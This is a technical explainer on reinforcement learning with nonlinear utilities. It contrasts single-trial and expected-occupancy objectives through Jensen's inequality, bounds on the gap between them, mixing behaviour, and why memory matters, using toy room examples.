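# Single-trial and expected-occupancy objectives in reinforcement learning with nonlinear utility

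## What are the two objectives, and why do they differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act over a sequence of steps. In the standard setting, the designer assigns a numerical reward to each state the agent can be in, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can on average. Many goals can be expressed this way, but some can't. For example, no fixed reward per room can express the goal of visiting every room of a building about equally often, because the value of another minute in the kitchen depends on how long the agent has already spent there. This goal is a nonlinear function of how the agent divides its time among states.

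When chance affects where the agent goes, the designer can apply a nonlinear function in two ways. One is to average the agent's time shares over all the episodes that might occur and apply the function to that average. The other is to apply the function to each episode's time shares and average the resulting scores. Both calculations give the same number with ordinary rewards, but with a nonlinear function one can give the highest possible score and the other the lowest, even for a very simple agent in a very simple world.

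### Policies and occupancies

Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has finite sets of states and actions, a distribution μ over starting states, a horizon T (the number of steps in an episode) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode, or trial, is one run from a starting state to the end of the horizon.

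A policy is the agent's rule, possibly randomized, for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and is the same at every step. A Markovian policy may also depend on the step number, so it can have the agent leave the kitchen at step 3 but stay there at step 50. A history-dependent policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the trial. Each class contains the one before it. Recent papers often use "non-Markovian" for history-dependent, and Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, uses "memoryless" for Markovian.

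Suppose the agent runs n trials under a policy π. The empirical occupancy d̂_n is the record of where the time went. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, define it as

d̂_n(s) = (steps spent in state s across all n trials) / (nT).

The entries of d̂_n add up to 1, and they are random because a new batch of trials will usually give different values. The expected occupancy d^π is the mean of d̂_n, d^π(s) = E[d̂_n(s)]. This mean is the same for every n because each trial contributes equally to it on average.

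For tasks with no natural end, *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses either a long-run average or a discounted count that gives step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. It also counts state-action pairs instead of states, so a goal can depend on what the agent does as well as where it is.

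Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case in which only a weighted sum of the occupancy matters. If state s pays reward r(s), the expected total over an episode is

E[Σ_t r(s_t)] = Σ_t Σ_s Pr(s_t = s) r(s) = T Σ_s r(s) d^π(s) = T (r · d^π),

because the probabilities Pr(s_t = s), summed over the T steps, come to T d^π(s). The factor T is the same for every policy, so papers usually drop it and write the objective as r · d^π. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning when the transition probabilities are uncertain, lists the discounted form of this linearity among the "crucial properties" of state-action frequencies.

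### The two objectives and Jensen's inequality

Now replace the reward vector by a utility F, a function that takes an occupancy and returns a score. The expected-occupancy objective is the utility of the average:

J_∞(π) = F(d^π).

The n-trial objective is the average utility of the pooled record of n trials:

J_n(π) = E[F(d̂_n)].

With n = 1 this becomes J_1(π) = E[F(d̂_1)], the single-trial objective, which scores each episode by itself.

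Many papers call J_∞ the infinite-trials objective because the pooled record of independent trials converges to d^π as the number of trials grows, so J_n approaches J_∞ when F is continuous. The subscript counts the episodes pooled into one record before F is applied. The name is easy to misread because running a policy forever, scoring each episode separately and averaging the scores would give J_1, not J_∞.

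For a linear utility the subscript makes no difference. Expectation passes through a weighted sum, so

J_n(π) = E[r · d̂_n] = r · E[d̂_n] = r · d^π = J_∞(π)

for every n. A designer with an ordinary reward can train a policy on averages over thousands of simulated episodes, deploy it once, and know that the training objective was also the right one for the single deployment.

Most of the nonlinear utilities in this literature are concave. A function F is concave when F(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y) for any two occupancies x and y and any λ between 0 and 1. In words, a mixture scores at least as well as the average of its ingredients' scores. This is enough to put J_∞ and J_n in order. With finitely many states and a finite horizon, n trials can produce only finitely many different records x_1, …, x_m, with probabilities p_1, …, p_m. Take two of them and replace both by their weighted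 mixture, giving it their combined probability. The average occupancy stays where it was, and by concavity the average score cannot fall. Repeat until one point remains. That point is Σ_k p_k x_k, which is d^π, and so

J_∞(π) = F(Σ_k p_k x_k) ≥ Σ_k p_k F(x_k) = J_n(π).

This is Jensen's inequality, and the difference J_∞(π) − J_n(π) is the Jensen gap. Some papers, including that of Santos and colleagues, minimise a convex cost f instead, which reverses the inequality. Setting F = −f converts between the two conventions. J_∞ is the more optimistic value under both.

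Mutti and colleagues describe the inequality as strict whenever F is strictly concave and n is finite, but this also requires the empirical occupancy to vary between runs. If a policy produces the same empirical occupancy every time, that occupancy equals its mean, so the gap is zero for any F. If such a policy π also maximises J_∞, it maximises J_n as well, because every other policy π′ satisfies J_n(π′) ≤ J_∞(π′) ≤ J_∞(π) = J_n(π).

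### A coin and two rooms

An example with two rooms, A and B, illustrates both objectives and why they differ. The agent starts in a doorway, enters one of the rooms, and then spends ten steps inside, choosing at each step whether to stay or cross to the other room. Only these ten steps count toward its occupancy d. The designer wants the agent to spread its time evenly, so she scores d by its entropy, H(d) = −Σ_s d(s) log₂ d(s), with 0 log 0 taken as 0. For two states, entropy runs from 0 bits (all the time in one room) to 1 bit (an even split).

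Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in the doorway and spends the whole episode in the room the coin picks. Half of all episodes have occupancy (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). The average occupancy is (1/2, 1/2), and its entropy is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit, the maximum, so J_∞ = 1. But each individual episode has entropy 0, so J_1 = 0. The Jensen gap is therefore 1 bit, the largest possible.

By contrast, an agent that starts in room A and switches rooms at every step spends five steps in each room in every episode. Its occupancy is always (1/2, 1/2), so it scores 1 bit on both objectives. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose its next room falls between these two extremes. Its expected occupancy is also (1/2, 1/2), but a single ten-step episode may split seven to three, or even more unevenly.

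| Policy, over ten steps | Expected occupancy | J_∞ (bits) | J_1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A throughout | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss, then stay | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 |
| A fresh toss for every step | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Alternate | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 1 |

The bottom three rows all score perfectly on J_∞, but on J_1 the single toss scores as badly as never leaving room A. If the agent received a reward of 1 per step in room A and 0 in room B, this distinction would disappear, because the single toss would receive 10 or 0, the alternating agent would always receive 5, and both would average 5.

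Pooling trials narrows the gap for the single-toss policy. Two episodes land in different rooms half the time, which makes their pooled record even, so J_2 = 0.5. With ten episodes, J_10 is about 0.92. This improvement matters only if someone cares about the pooled record.

All four policies in the table are stationary, and the alternating one is deterministic. So even without memory, the two objectives can differ, and a policy can do well on both. In more complex environments, the best single-trial policy may need to depend on past states.

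The effect also occurs over an infinite horizon. Santos and colleagues use an endless version in which the agent leaves a starting state for one of two others and stays there forever. Their cost is the sum of the squared occupancies, which is lowest when time is spread evenly across the states. If the agent chooses each branch with equal probability and γ = 0.9, the expected occupancy is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) and its utility, the negative of the cost, is −0.415. Any single trial, though infinitely long, has occupancy (0.1, 0.9, 0) or (0.1, 0, 0.9) and utility −0.82.

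### Goals that designers write this way

Spreading out evenly is a real objective in reinforcement learning, called pure exploration or state-entropy maximisation. It trains an agent that has no task yet to cover its environment. In imitation, another common goal, the learner tries to match a target occupancy d_E taken from an expert's demonstrations. It often measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Squared distance to the target is an alternative. Santos and colleagues also study the quadratic form dᵀAd, where A is a positive-definite matrix, which generalises the sum of squares. Here are these goals as utilities to maximise, with the scores of the single-toss policy when the target is an even split and A is the identity.

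| Goal | Utility F(d) | J_∞ | J_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-entropy exploration | −Σ_s d(s) log₂ d(s) | 1 | 0 |
| Imitation, KL divergence | −Σ_s d(s) log₂ [d(s)/d_E(s)] | 0 | −1 |
| Imitation, squared distance | −Σ_s [d(s) − d_E(s)]² | 0 | −1/2 |
| Quadratic cost | −dᵀAd | −1/2 | −1 |

In both imitation rows, the single-toss agent counts under J_∞ as a perfect copy of an expert who divides each day between two rooms, even though anyone watching the agent for a day would see that it behaves differently.

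Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained reinforcement learning (maximise r · d subject to λ · d ≤ c) among the problems for which the number of trials makes no difference. This is correct if the constraint applies to the expected occupancy, as it does throughout their derivation, but not if every episode must satisfy it. For example, the single-toss agent satisfies "spend at most half the time in room A" on average but violates it in about half of its episodes.

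### Where the distinction comes from

The mathematics of occupancies is much older than its use in machine learning. Cyrus Derman, an operations researcher, devoted a chapter of his 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* to state-action frequencies and constrained problems, and Kallenberg treats that chapter as the starting point for constrained MDPs. Kallenberg writes that rewards and costs are in many cases "specified in terms of expectations of some function of the state-action frequencies". Taken literally, this is the single-trial objective, but the formulas that follow average the frequencies first and then apply the function. The rewards and costs in those problems were linear, so both orders gave the same result and there was little reason to distinguish them.

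*A property of sequential control processes* (Strauch and Veinott, 1966) cites a 1964 result of Derman's that when the criterion depends on long-run average probabilities of visits, it is enough to consider policies that, like the single-toss policy, randomise once at the start and then follow a fixed deterministic rule. Considering only these policies therefore loses nothing under an expected-occupancy criterion. This simplifies the theory, but it is a warning for anyone who cares about the individual run, because each run follows only one of the deterministic rules.

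*Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) later distinguished the two kinds of frequency explicitly, defining the frequency along a sample path as a random variable and the expected frequency as its mean. It also treats a nonlinear criterion, average reward minus a penalty on the variance of the per-step reward, and shows that this criterion depends only on expected frequencies. This utility is convex, so Jensen's inequality reverses. In the two rooms, with a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, the single-toss policy has a variance of 1/4 under expected occupancy but no variance within any one episode, so J_1 gives the higher score.

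The difference also appears in constrained problems. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), constraints on expected frequencies, unlike constraints on the sample path, can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

*On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) contains the closest earlier example to the two rooms. The system has two states, and the action picks the next one. The target is to spend half the time staying in state 1 and half staying in state 2, with almost no switching. If the system starts in either state with equal chance and never moves, the expected frequencies match the target exactly, but every run stays in one state forever. No stationary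 policy makes the empirical frequencies converge to the target with certainty. A time-dependent policy can do so by visiting the states for longer and longer stretches, in the sequence 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and so on.

Mutti and colleagues credit Hazan and colleagues with introducing nonlinear utilities to reinforcement learning as a general framework in 2019, with state entropy as the leading case. The framework is now called convex reinforcement learning, although the objective is concave when the problem is stated as maximisation. It adopted J_∞ as its objective for computational reasons. In the long-run setting, an occupancy is achievable if the flow into each state equals the time the agent spends there, and the achievable occupancies form a convex set. When a concave F is maximised over this set, every local maximum is also a global one, even if the same objective is not concave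 in the policy's parameters. The optimal policy can then be computed from the best occupancy by choosing each action in a state with probability equal to its share of the time spent there.

The objection came from Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is a trading strategy that its owner can deploy in the real market only once, so a good average across other possible markets is no help if that run goes badly. Jensen's inequality was already well known. The paper's point was that the field optimised J_∞ by default, even though the applications it cited, such as imitation, risk-averse control and exploration, usually allow only a few trials or just one. The paper disputes the assumptions that the two objectives are interchangeable, that such problems are always computationally tractable, and that stationary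 policies are in general sufficient. The 2023 paper by Mutti and colleagues extends the analysis to batches of several trials.

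## How large is the gap between them, and when does it vanish?

In the two rooms, four policies had Jensen gaps ranging from 0 to 1 bit under the same utility. The size of the gap depends on how much a policy's occupancy varies from trial to trial and how sharply the utility curves over the occupancies that occur. The gap is zero if the occupancy doesn't vary, as with the alternating agent, or if the utility is linear over those occupancies. Otherwise, the gap has a computable lower bound.

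### A floor from curvature

A utility F is c-strongly concave, for some c > 0, if it falls away from each of its tangent planes at least as fast as a quadratic does:

F(y) ≤ F(x) + ∇F(x) · (y − x) − (c/2)‖y − x‖²,

where ∇F(x) is the vector of slopes at x and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Santos and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap from this property. Set x = d^π and y = d̂_n, and average over all the batches of n trials that might occur. The slope term averages to zero because the mean of d̂_n is d^π, which leaves

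J_∞(π) − J_n(π) ≥ (c/2) E‖d̂_n − d^π‖².

The expected squared distance is the sum of the variances of the entries of d̂_n. Pooling n independent trials divides each variance by n, so

J_∞(π) − J_n(π) ≥ (c/2n) Σ_s Var[d̂_1(s)].

Apart from n and c, every term on the right-hand side describes a single trial. In the discounted setting, the occupancy of a state is (1 − γ) times the discounted return of an agent that receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state. Formulas for the variance of such returns go back to the early 1980s, so a designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the lower bound without running any trials.

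The constant c depends on the goal. For the quadratic utility −dᵀAd, it is twice the smallest eigenvalue of A. For entropy and KL imitation, it is 1 with natural logarithms, or about 1.44 in bits. With natural logarithms, the second derivative of entropy with respect to d(s) is −1/d(s), which is at most −1 because no share d(s) exceeds 1.

The endless example, with its two absorbing states that the agent never leaves, shows the bound at its best. Its utility is −‖d‖², so c = 2. With γ = 0.9 and a fair coin between the branches, the starting state's share never varies, and each absorbing state's share is 0.9 or 0, which is a variance of 0.2025. The two variances add up to 0.405, so the floor is 0.405/n. For this utility it is also the exact gap, because a quadratic function has no terms beyond the ones in the inequality. Since J_∞ = −0.415,

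J_n = −(0.415 + 0.405/n).

Pooling two trials raises the average score from −0.82 to −0.6175, and pooling ten raises it to −0.4555. For a general discount factor γ, the gap is γ²/(2n), so it grows with γ and approaches 1/(2n) as γ approaches 1.

With other utilities, the floor can be well below the actual gap. The single-toss policy in the two rooms has a variance of 1/4 in each room, so the floor for one trial is 0.36 bits, while the actual gap is 1 bit. For ten pooled trials, the floor is 0.036 bits and the gap is about 0.077 bits. The floor is low because it uses the smallest curvature entropy has anywhere, whereas the curvature is twice as large at an even split and grows without limit as the split becomes one-sided.

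### What the designer can lose

The gap measures how far J_∞ overstates a policy's n-trial score. A designer who has optimised J_∞ may care more about her loss, which is how much better she could have done by optimising J_n. This loss can be much smaller than the gap. In the absorbing example, every trial scores the same whichever branch the agent takes, so the fair coin has a gap of 0.405 but no loss on J_1. In the two rooms, the loss on J_1 is one bit if the optimiser happens to return the single toss and zero if it returns alternation.

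For a concave utility the loss never exceeds the gap of the policy she actually deploys. Let π* maximise J_∞ and π† maximise J_n. Jensen's inequality and the optimality of π* give J_n(π†) ≤ J_∞(π†) ≤ J_∞(π*), and therefore

J_n(π†) − J_n(π*) ≤ J_∞(π*) − J_n(π*).

The right-hand side doesn't involve π†, which may be very hard to find. So a designer can train a policy on J_∞, simulate it, and compare its scores on J_n and J_∞. If they are close, no other policy can do much better on J_n.

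A ceiling on the gap follows if F has limited slope. Call F L-Lipschitz if |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖₁, where ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. For n independent trials and S states,

J_∞(π) − J_n(π) ≤ L Σ_s E|d̂_n(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ L Σ_s √(Var[d̂_1(s)]/n) ≤ L Σ_s √(d^π(s)/n) ≤ L√(S/n).

The first step applies the Lipschitz condition. The second holds because an average absolute deviation is never larger than the standard deviation. The third holds because a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m has variance at most m(1 − m), which is at most m. The last holds because if S shares add up to 1, their square roots add up to at most √S.

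### Testing the published upper bound

Mutti and colleagues give a different ceiling on the loss, in both their 2022 and 2023 papers. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J_n(π†) − J_n(π*)| ≤ 4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n).

J_n is already an average over all possible outcomes, and π† and π* are fixed policies, so the left-hand side is a single number. The inequality is therefore either true or false and should not be stated with a probability. The probability comes from the proof, which bounds the distance between empirical and expected occupancies with high probability and then applies that bound to the average distance, which leaves out the rare batches where the distance is larger. The inequality is still true for concave utilities and independent trials, because the smaller bound L√(S/n) holds with certainty.

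The published bound is also very loose. Two occupancies can differ by at most 2 in the ‖·‖₁ distance, so the loss cannot exceed 2L. A cruder argument, which adds the gaps of π† and π* separately, gives 4L. With the horizon and number of states from the 2023 exploration experiment, T = 6 and S = 3, and with δ = 0.05, the published bound is about 146L/√n. It stays above 4L until n is about 1,300, and above 2L until n is about 5,300. At n = 1, the paper's main case, it exceeds 2L for every horizon and every number of states. The simpler bound gives 1.73L for one trial, which is below 2L and so rules out some losses.

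Much of the excess comes from the last line of the proof, which adds a factor of 2T that the earlier lines don't require. Without that factor, the bound would drop below 2L at about 37 trials. Mutti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't account for the particular problem, but they argue that it is "not vacuous in several relevant applications" and cite their experiments as support. The experiments can show that a loss occurs, but not that the bound is informative, because no possible loss in a single trial would come near it.

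Santos and colleagues put a probability where it belongs, on the score of one realised batch. If each of n discounted trials stops after H steps and there are K state-action pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|J_∞(π) − F(d̂_n)| ≤ L(√(2K log(2H/δ)/n) + 2γ^H).

This bound is useful to someone who will see only one batch and wants to know how badly it might turn out. It grows slowly with H because the proof controls every time step separately, but the real deviation doesn't grow this way as trials get longer.

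The lower bound on the gap shrinks like 1/n and the upper bound like 1/√n. Each rate is correct for some utilities. If F is smooth, the slope term averages to zero, leaving a gap proportional to the variance, which shrinks like 1/n. If F has a kink at the expected occupancy, there is no single slope, so this cancellation can fail and the gap can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. Kinks arise in adversarial problems, where an opponent picks the worst of several cost vectors and the utility is −max_k (c_k · d). In the two-room example, the cost vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give F(d) = −|d(A) − d(B)|. The single-toss policy then has J_∞ = 0, and its gap over n pooled trials is roughly 0.8/√n. With 100 trials, the gap is about 0.08, compared with 0.005 under −‖d‖².

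### Entropy needs its own bound

The bound L√(S/n) doesn't apply to entropy, the most common objective in this literature. The slope of −x log x is −log x − 1, which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so entropy has no finite L on the full set of occupancies. KL imitation has the same problem. The problem is common because a short trial often misses some states, which puts its occupancy on the boundary of that set. Requiring every state's share to stay above a small minimum restores a finite L, but the empirical occupancy of a trial that skips a state doesn't meet this requirement.

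A different argument avoids slopes. For entropy, the Jensen gap equals the average KL divergence of d̂_n from d^π, as one can check by writing out both terms. A KL divergence is at most log(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ_s (d̂_n(s) − d^π(s))²/d^π(s). The variance bound used above makes the average of χ² at most (S − 1)/n, and applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm gives

J_∞(π) − J_n(π) ≤ log(1 + (S − 1)/n).

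In the two-room example, the bound is exactly 1 bit for a single trial, which equals the gap of the single-toss policy. For ten trials, the bound is 0.14 bits, about twice the true gap. The same bound applies to KL imitation when the expert visits every state, because the KL utility differs from entropy only by a term linear in d, which adds nothing to the gap.

### When one long trial is enough

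More trials shrink the gap, but infinitely long trials make it vanish only under some conditions. Mutti and colleagues wrote in 2022, and repeated in 2023, that the difference between finite and infinite trials "fades away" in the infinite-horizon formulation. They made this remark while discussing related work and did not prove it. Santos and colleagues show that it is true or false depending on whether the agent can get permanently stuck in different places, and whether the occupancy is a long-run average or a discounted one.

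In the long-run average setting, the agent's movements under a stationary policy form a Markov chain. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps revisiting every state. Any other state is transient, meaning the agent visits it only finitely many times, so the fraction of an infinite run spent there is zero. An MDP is unichain if every deterministic stationary policy produces exactly one recurrent class, and multichain otherwise.

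In a unichain MDP, every infinite run under a stationary policy ends up in the same recurrent class. The ergodic theorem for Markov chains, a version of the law of large numbers, then guarantees with probability 1 that the share of time spent in each state converges to a fixed value, wherever the run began. A single trial therefore has the same occupancy as the average of all trials, so the gap is zero for every continuous, bounded F, regardless of its curvature.

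This result covers stationary policies only. Suppose that in each room one action leads to room A with probability 0.9 and another leads to room B with probability 0.9. Every stationary policy has a single recurrent class. But an agent with memory can choose one of the two actions at random on the first step and repeat it forever. Half of its runs have occupancy (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.9). The average occupancy is even and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each run has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gap is 0.53 bits no matter how long the run lasts. The designer can avoid this policy without lowering either objective, because in a unichain problem some stationary policy maximises the long-run J_∞. Since that policy's gap is zero, it also maximises J_1 among all policies, including those with memory.

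In a multichain MDP, a run may settle in one of several classes and stay there. Write α_l for the probability that it settles in class l and μ_l(s) for the share of time it then spends in state s. If F depends only on states, the lower bound of Santos and colleagues becomes

J_∞(π) − J_n(π) ≥ (c/2n) Σ_l α_l(1 − α_l) Σ_s μ_l(s)².

In the absorbing example this is 1/(2n), which matches the limit of the discounted gap as γ approaches 1. When the classes are large, the inner sum is small and the bound can be misleading. For example, suppose a fair coin sends the agent into one of two wings of 50 rooms each, where it visits every room equally often. For entropy, the lower bound on the gap is less than 0.01 bits, but the actual single-trial gap is 1 bit, because the expected occupancy is uniform over 100 rooms and each run's occupancy is uniform over 50. Under entropy, the long-run single-trial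 gap equals the entropy of the distribution over classes, however many states the classes contain.

A multichain MDP doesn't always have a gap. The original two rooms are multichain because an agent that always stays put creates two recurrent classes, but the alternating agent has no gap there. Santos and colleagues' imitation example is also multichain, yet every stationary policy in it has a gap of zero, because only one policy creates two recurrent classes and the agent can't reach one of them from the starting state.

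### Why discounting keeps the gap

With discounting, early steps carry most of the weight even in an infinitely long run. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight and the first 22 carry 90%. Later steps therefore have too little weight to even out what happens by chance early in the run. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) show in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that a policy that is optimal for single trials cut off after H steps falls short of the best policy for full-length trials by at most 8Lγ^H. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, that is about 0.0002L. Lengthening a discounted trial beyond this point has almost no effect on its score, so it can't substitute for running more trials.

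Santos and colleagues tested both effects in their study of the number of trials, using small exploration, imitation and absorbing problems with 100 random seeds. With infinitely long trials, the gap disappeared as γ approached 1 in the exploration and imitation problems, where the chosen policies had a single recurrent class, but remained in the absorbing problem. They then added a little noise to the transitions so that the agent could jump from any state to any other, which made all three problems unichain. The gap then disappeared in all three as γ approached 1, but remained for fixed values of γ below 1.

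### Slow mixing

The noise experiment also suggests a practical limit to the unichain result. A tiny chance of moving between two otherwise separate regions is enough to make an MDP unichain, but the theorem is about infinite runs, and a real deployment may end long before the agent makes such a move.

Suppose the two rooms leak. The agent tosses a fair coin in the doorway and tries to stay in the room it enters, but at each step it slips into the other room with probability 1/1,000. An attempt to cross fails with the same probability. Every policy now has a single recurrent class. The long-run gap of the staying policy is exactly zero, whereas without the leak it would be 1/2 under F(d) = −‖d‖². For runs of finite length, the variance of the time shares gives these gaps:

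| Steps in the trial | Single-trial gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.497 |
| 1,000 | 0.284 |
| 10,000 | 0.047 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 |
| Infinite | 0 |

In ten steps the agent has less than a 1% chance of changing rooms, so the trial is nearly the same as one without a leak. After 1,000 steps, the average time between slips, more than half of the original gap remains. For long trials of T steps, the gap is about 500/T. The unichain result is informative only when the trial lasts many times longer than the chain's mixing time, which is how long it takes for the chain's state to become nearly independent of where it started. Discounting imposes a similar limit. In the leaky rooms with infinitely long trials, the gap is 0.49 at γ = 0.9 and 0.42 at γ = 0.99, and falls to 0.02 only at γ = 0.9999.

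A designer who wants to rely on the long-run theorem therefore needs to know both whether the MDP is unichain and how often it moves between regions of the state space, relative to the length of the deployment. If a robot can move between two wings of a building but does so only once a month, a one-day deployment is effectively a multichain problem.

### The 2023 experiments

The theory does not show how much a designer loses in an actual problem. Mutti and colleagues compared the two objectives in very small environments, with one test each on exploration, imitation and risk aversion. In each test, they computed one policy that maximises J_1 and another meant to maximise J_∞, ran each policy 1,000 times, and scored every episode separately.

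To find the single-trial policy, they treated every possible history as a separate state, gave the agent a reward of F(d̂_1) at the end of the episode, and solved the enlarged problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. To find the policy for J_∞, they maximised F over the achievable long-run occupancies and computed the action probabilities from the maximising occupancy. The resulting policy is randomised and does not depend on history.

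In the exploration test, the agent had three states, six steps and an entropy utility. The single-trial policy spent two steps in each state in every episode, so it always reached the maximum entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The policy for J_∞ randomised its actions in all three states and in some episodes visited them unevenly. In the imitation test, the expert divided its time (1/3, 2/3) between two states and the agent had twelve steps. The single-trial policy matched this split by spending four steps in one state and eight in the other, which gave a KL divergence of zero. The policy for J_∞ did not match the split in some episodes.

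Mutti and colleagues plot the average scores of the policies for J_∞ but do not state them in the text. A simple calculation for two agents with perfect expected occupancy indicates how much randomising can lose. An exploring agent that picked one of three states independently and uniformly at each of six steps would visit each state exactly twice in only 12% of episodes. Its average entropy would be 1.30 bits, almost a fifth below the maximum. An imitating agent that picked between two states independently at each of twelve steps, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, would match the expert exactly in only 24% of episodes, but its average KL divergence would be small, at about 0.06 bits.

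The experiments show that the loss is real, but they give little evidence of how common or how large it is elsewhere. Mutti and colleagues chose environments "as simple as possible" to suggest that the problem is general. These environments do show that the loss doesn't require unusual conditions, but they also allow a perfect single-trial score, and a few unlucky steps make up a large part of each episode. In their paper on planning, Santos and colleagues call these results preliminary and note that the enlarged state space restricts the method to very small problems.

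Another weakness of the comparison is that Mutti and colleagues computed the policy for J_∞ from equations that describe an agent in its long-run steady state and include neither the starting state nor the horizon. A policy with the ideal long-run occupancy can have a somewhat different expected occupancy over its first six steps, especially if it always starts in the same state. Some of its shortfall may therefore come from optimising for the wrong horizon rather than from averaging before applying the utility. Reporting J_∞ for the actual six or twelve steps next to J_1 would have separated the two effects.

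## Why can the best policy for a single trial need memory?

In the two-room example, the alternating agent gets a perfect score in every episode without memory, because its current room determines where it should go next. An agent needs memory when it can reach the same place at the same step with different pasts that require different actions.

### A hub with two rooms

Suppose an agent starts in a hub with doors to room 1 and room 2. At the first step, one door opens at random, each with equal probability. The agent spends one step in that room and returns to the hub. It then chooses a room itself, and the episode ends after one step there. Every episode has four steps (hub, room, hub, room), and the utility is the entropy of the occupancy over the three states.

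If the agent visits both rooms, its occupancy is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it visits the same room twice, its occupancy is split evenly between the hub and that room, which has an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that remembers the first room can choose the other one and score 1.5 every time. An agent without memory knows only that it is in the hub at the third step. If it picks room 1 with probability p, it avoids a repeat with probability ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½. This doesn't depend on p, so every memoryless policy has J_1 = 1.25.

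The transition probabilities in this example depend on the step number, because the first move ignores the agent's action. An MDP with fixed probabilities behaves in nearly the same way if the agent starts in a random room, moves to the hub and then chooses a room. The agent then scores 1.58 bits with memory and 1.25 bits without it.

Memory does not help the agent under J_∞. A memoryless agent that tosses a fair coin on its second visit to the hub has the same expected occupancy as the agent with memory, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so J_∞ is 1.5 for both.

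The loss doesn't shrink in larger buildings. If each room becomes a wing of 50 rooms that the agent tours evenly, and we ignore the few steps spent in the hub, an agent with memory covers all 100 rooms and scores 6.64 bits. An agent without memory can't tell which wing it has already toured, so it repeats a wing half the time and averages 6.14 bits, half a bit less.

### A deterministic policy with memory is always enough

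An optimal single-trial policy may need memory, but it never needs to randomise. To see why, return to the enlarged problem from the 2023 experiments, in which every history h is a state and the only reward comes at the end. Let W(h) be the best expected utility that the agent can still achieve after h. For a complete history, W(h) = F(d_h), where d_h is the occupancy that h produces. For a shorter history ending in state s,

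W(h) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) W(h, a, s′).

For instance, when the agent is in the hub after visiting room 1, choosing room 1 is worth 1 and choosing room 2 is worth 1.5, so W = 1.5. An agent that randomises after h gets a weighted average of the options' values, which can't exceed the largest of them. A deterministic policy that always takes a maximising action is therefore optimal among all policies.

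Mutti and colleagues prove this as the first lemma in their 2023 analysis of single trials. The result holds for any utility, concave or not, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Santos and colleagues prove the corresponding result for discounted trials that stop after a fixed number of steps.

The current state and the running occupancy (the visit counts so far) are enough for the agent to choose the best action, because F depends on how often the agent visits each state and not on the order of the visits. An agent whose goal is a nonlinear function of several kinds of reward needs memory for the same reason, and has to keep track of the rewards it has already collected.

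### Why the expected-occupancy objective doesn't need memory

For J_∞, some Markovian policy is always optimal. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, set out the argument, which they take from a standard textbook on MDPs. Start with any history-dependent policy π. Write d_t(s) for the probability that it is in state s at step t, and d_t(s, a) for the probability that it is in s and takes action a. Then build a memoryless twin π′ from the action frequencies:

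π′_t(a | s) = d_t(s, a) / d_t(s).

Both policies start from the same state distribution. If their state distributions match at step t, each state-action pair is equally likely under both policies at that step, so their state distributions also match at step t + 1. By induction, their state-action distributions match at every step. The twin therefore has the same expected occupancy and the same J_∞ as π.

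In the hub, the agent with memory chooses each room in half of all episodes, so its memoryless twin chooses each room with probability 1/2. The twin visits every state at every step with the same probability as the agent with memory, but its second room is independent of its first. The two agents therefore have the same J_∞, which depends only on these step-by-step probabilities, but their J_1 can differ because it depends on which visits occur together in one trial.

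The twin may have to randomise. A memoryless agent that always chooses room 1 has expected occupancy (1/2, 3/8, 1/8), so its J_∞ is 1.41 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the agent that flips a coin. Both agents have a J_1 of 1.25 bits.

When F is concave, the twin also limits how much memory can help. If π is the best history-dependent policy and π′ is its twin, then J_1(π) ≤ J_∞(π) = J_∞(π′). So, as with the designer's loss, the agent's loss from giving up memory is at most the twin's Jensen gap. In the hub, the agent's loss and the gap are both 0.25 bits.

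### Does the best Markovian policy have to randomise?

Mutti and colleagues go further in the 2023 paper. They argue that "the best policy within the space of Markovian policies has to be randomized", and that this randomisation is what costs it performance. Their measure of the cost is the value gap,

V(π) = F* − J_1(π),

where F* is the highest single-trial score of any policy. The value gap compares two policies on one objective, unlike the Jensen gap, which compares two objectives for one policy.

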